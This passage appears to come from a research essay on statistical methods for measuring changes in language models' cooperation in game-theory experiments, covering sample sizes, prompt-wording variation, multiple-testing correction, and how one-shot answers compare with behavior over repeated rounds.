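With 300 runs per condition and cooperation rates near 74%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. A change of less than about 7 points could therefore easily be chance. The interaction combines four rates, so its standard error is 5.1 points and its threshold is about 10.

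A true effect exactly at the threshold would still be missed half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at rates near 74%, a study needs roughly this many runs of each game, both before and after training:

| True effect | To detect a change in one game | To detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 10 points | 300 | 600 |
| 15 points | 130 | 270 |

Running the same prompt more times doesn't show how a model would respond to other wordings. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions listed in the prompt, Qwen3-14B's cooperation fell by 58 points.

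Spreading the runs over several wordings gives a better estimate of the average cooperation rate over all wordings. If cooperation rates vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points, the estimate has a standard error of about 10 points with 300 runs of one prompt, but only about 4 points with 25 runs of each of 12 prompts. Using the same wordings before and after training also cancels out any part of their effect that training leaves unchanged.

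*Do Language Models Mix?* follows this plan, with 12 versions of each prompt and 40 replies to each version from its open models. Its pooled margin of error for those models is about 2.6 points, which is what 1,440 independent replies would give, so the margin probably doesn't account for differences between wordings. A study also needs several student models trained separately on the same examples.

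Testing many settings makes a false positive more likely. If training had no effect on the interaction in any setting, five independent tests at the usual 5% level would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result, and 20 tests would have a 64% chance. Bin Tareaf used the Holm correction, which sets stricter thresholds for smaller p-values. With five tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.01, the next below 0.0125, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

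### From single choices to longer interactions

Even a well-measured change in a one-shot game may not predict how a model behaves over many rounds. Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B in a repeated Dilemma. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Four models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini did so 41 of 50 times. All five always cooperated after mutual cooperation, but they differed after a defection.

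The models then played ten-round games against each other and themselves. When the prompt said that a game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round, much as the single answers had suggested. But because no model defected, these games didn't test the models' answers about how they would respond to a defection.

Those single answers weren't one-shot choices either, because the prompt said that the interaction would last several rounds. The known last round of a ten-round game is closer to a one-shot Dilemma, since defecting earns more and the partner can't retaliate. Only GPT-5 defected in that round. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated, although in Cobben and colleagues' one-shot Dilemmas with bare payoffs they cooperated in only about 50% and 29% of answers, respectively. The prompts and payoffs differed, but nine rounds of mutual cooperation may also explain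 part of the difference.

Abels and colleagues found a larger mismatch in the opposite direction. They gave three open models 15 kinds of one-off task, such as dividing money or paying for environmental benefits, and had them play three social dilemmas lasting one to five rounds. The models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own in the one-off tasks, but gave it almost no weight in the dilemmas. Even in the final round, when planning ahead no longer mattered, they earned more for themselves than their one-off answers predicted.

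Most of those tasks had no other player making a choice, so the result doesn't show that one-shot matrix games are equally poor predictors. Models fitted to one of the three dilemmas did help predict choices in the others, which suggests that a test works better when it resembles the situation it is meant to predict. Researchers could test whether extra defection in the Delight extends beyond a single round by having the same trained students play one-shot and ten-round versions with the same payoffs and labels. The partner should always cooperate, so that the students have no defection to punish.
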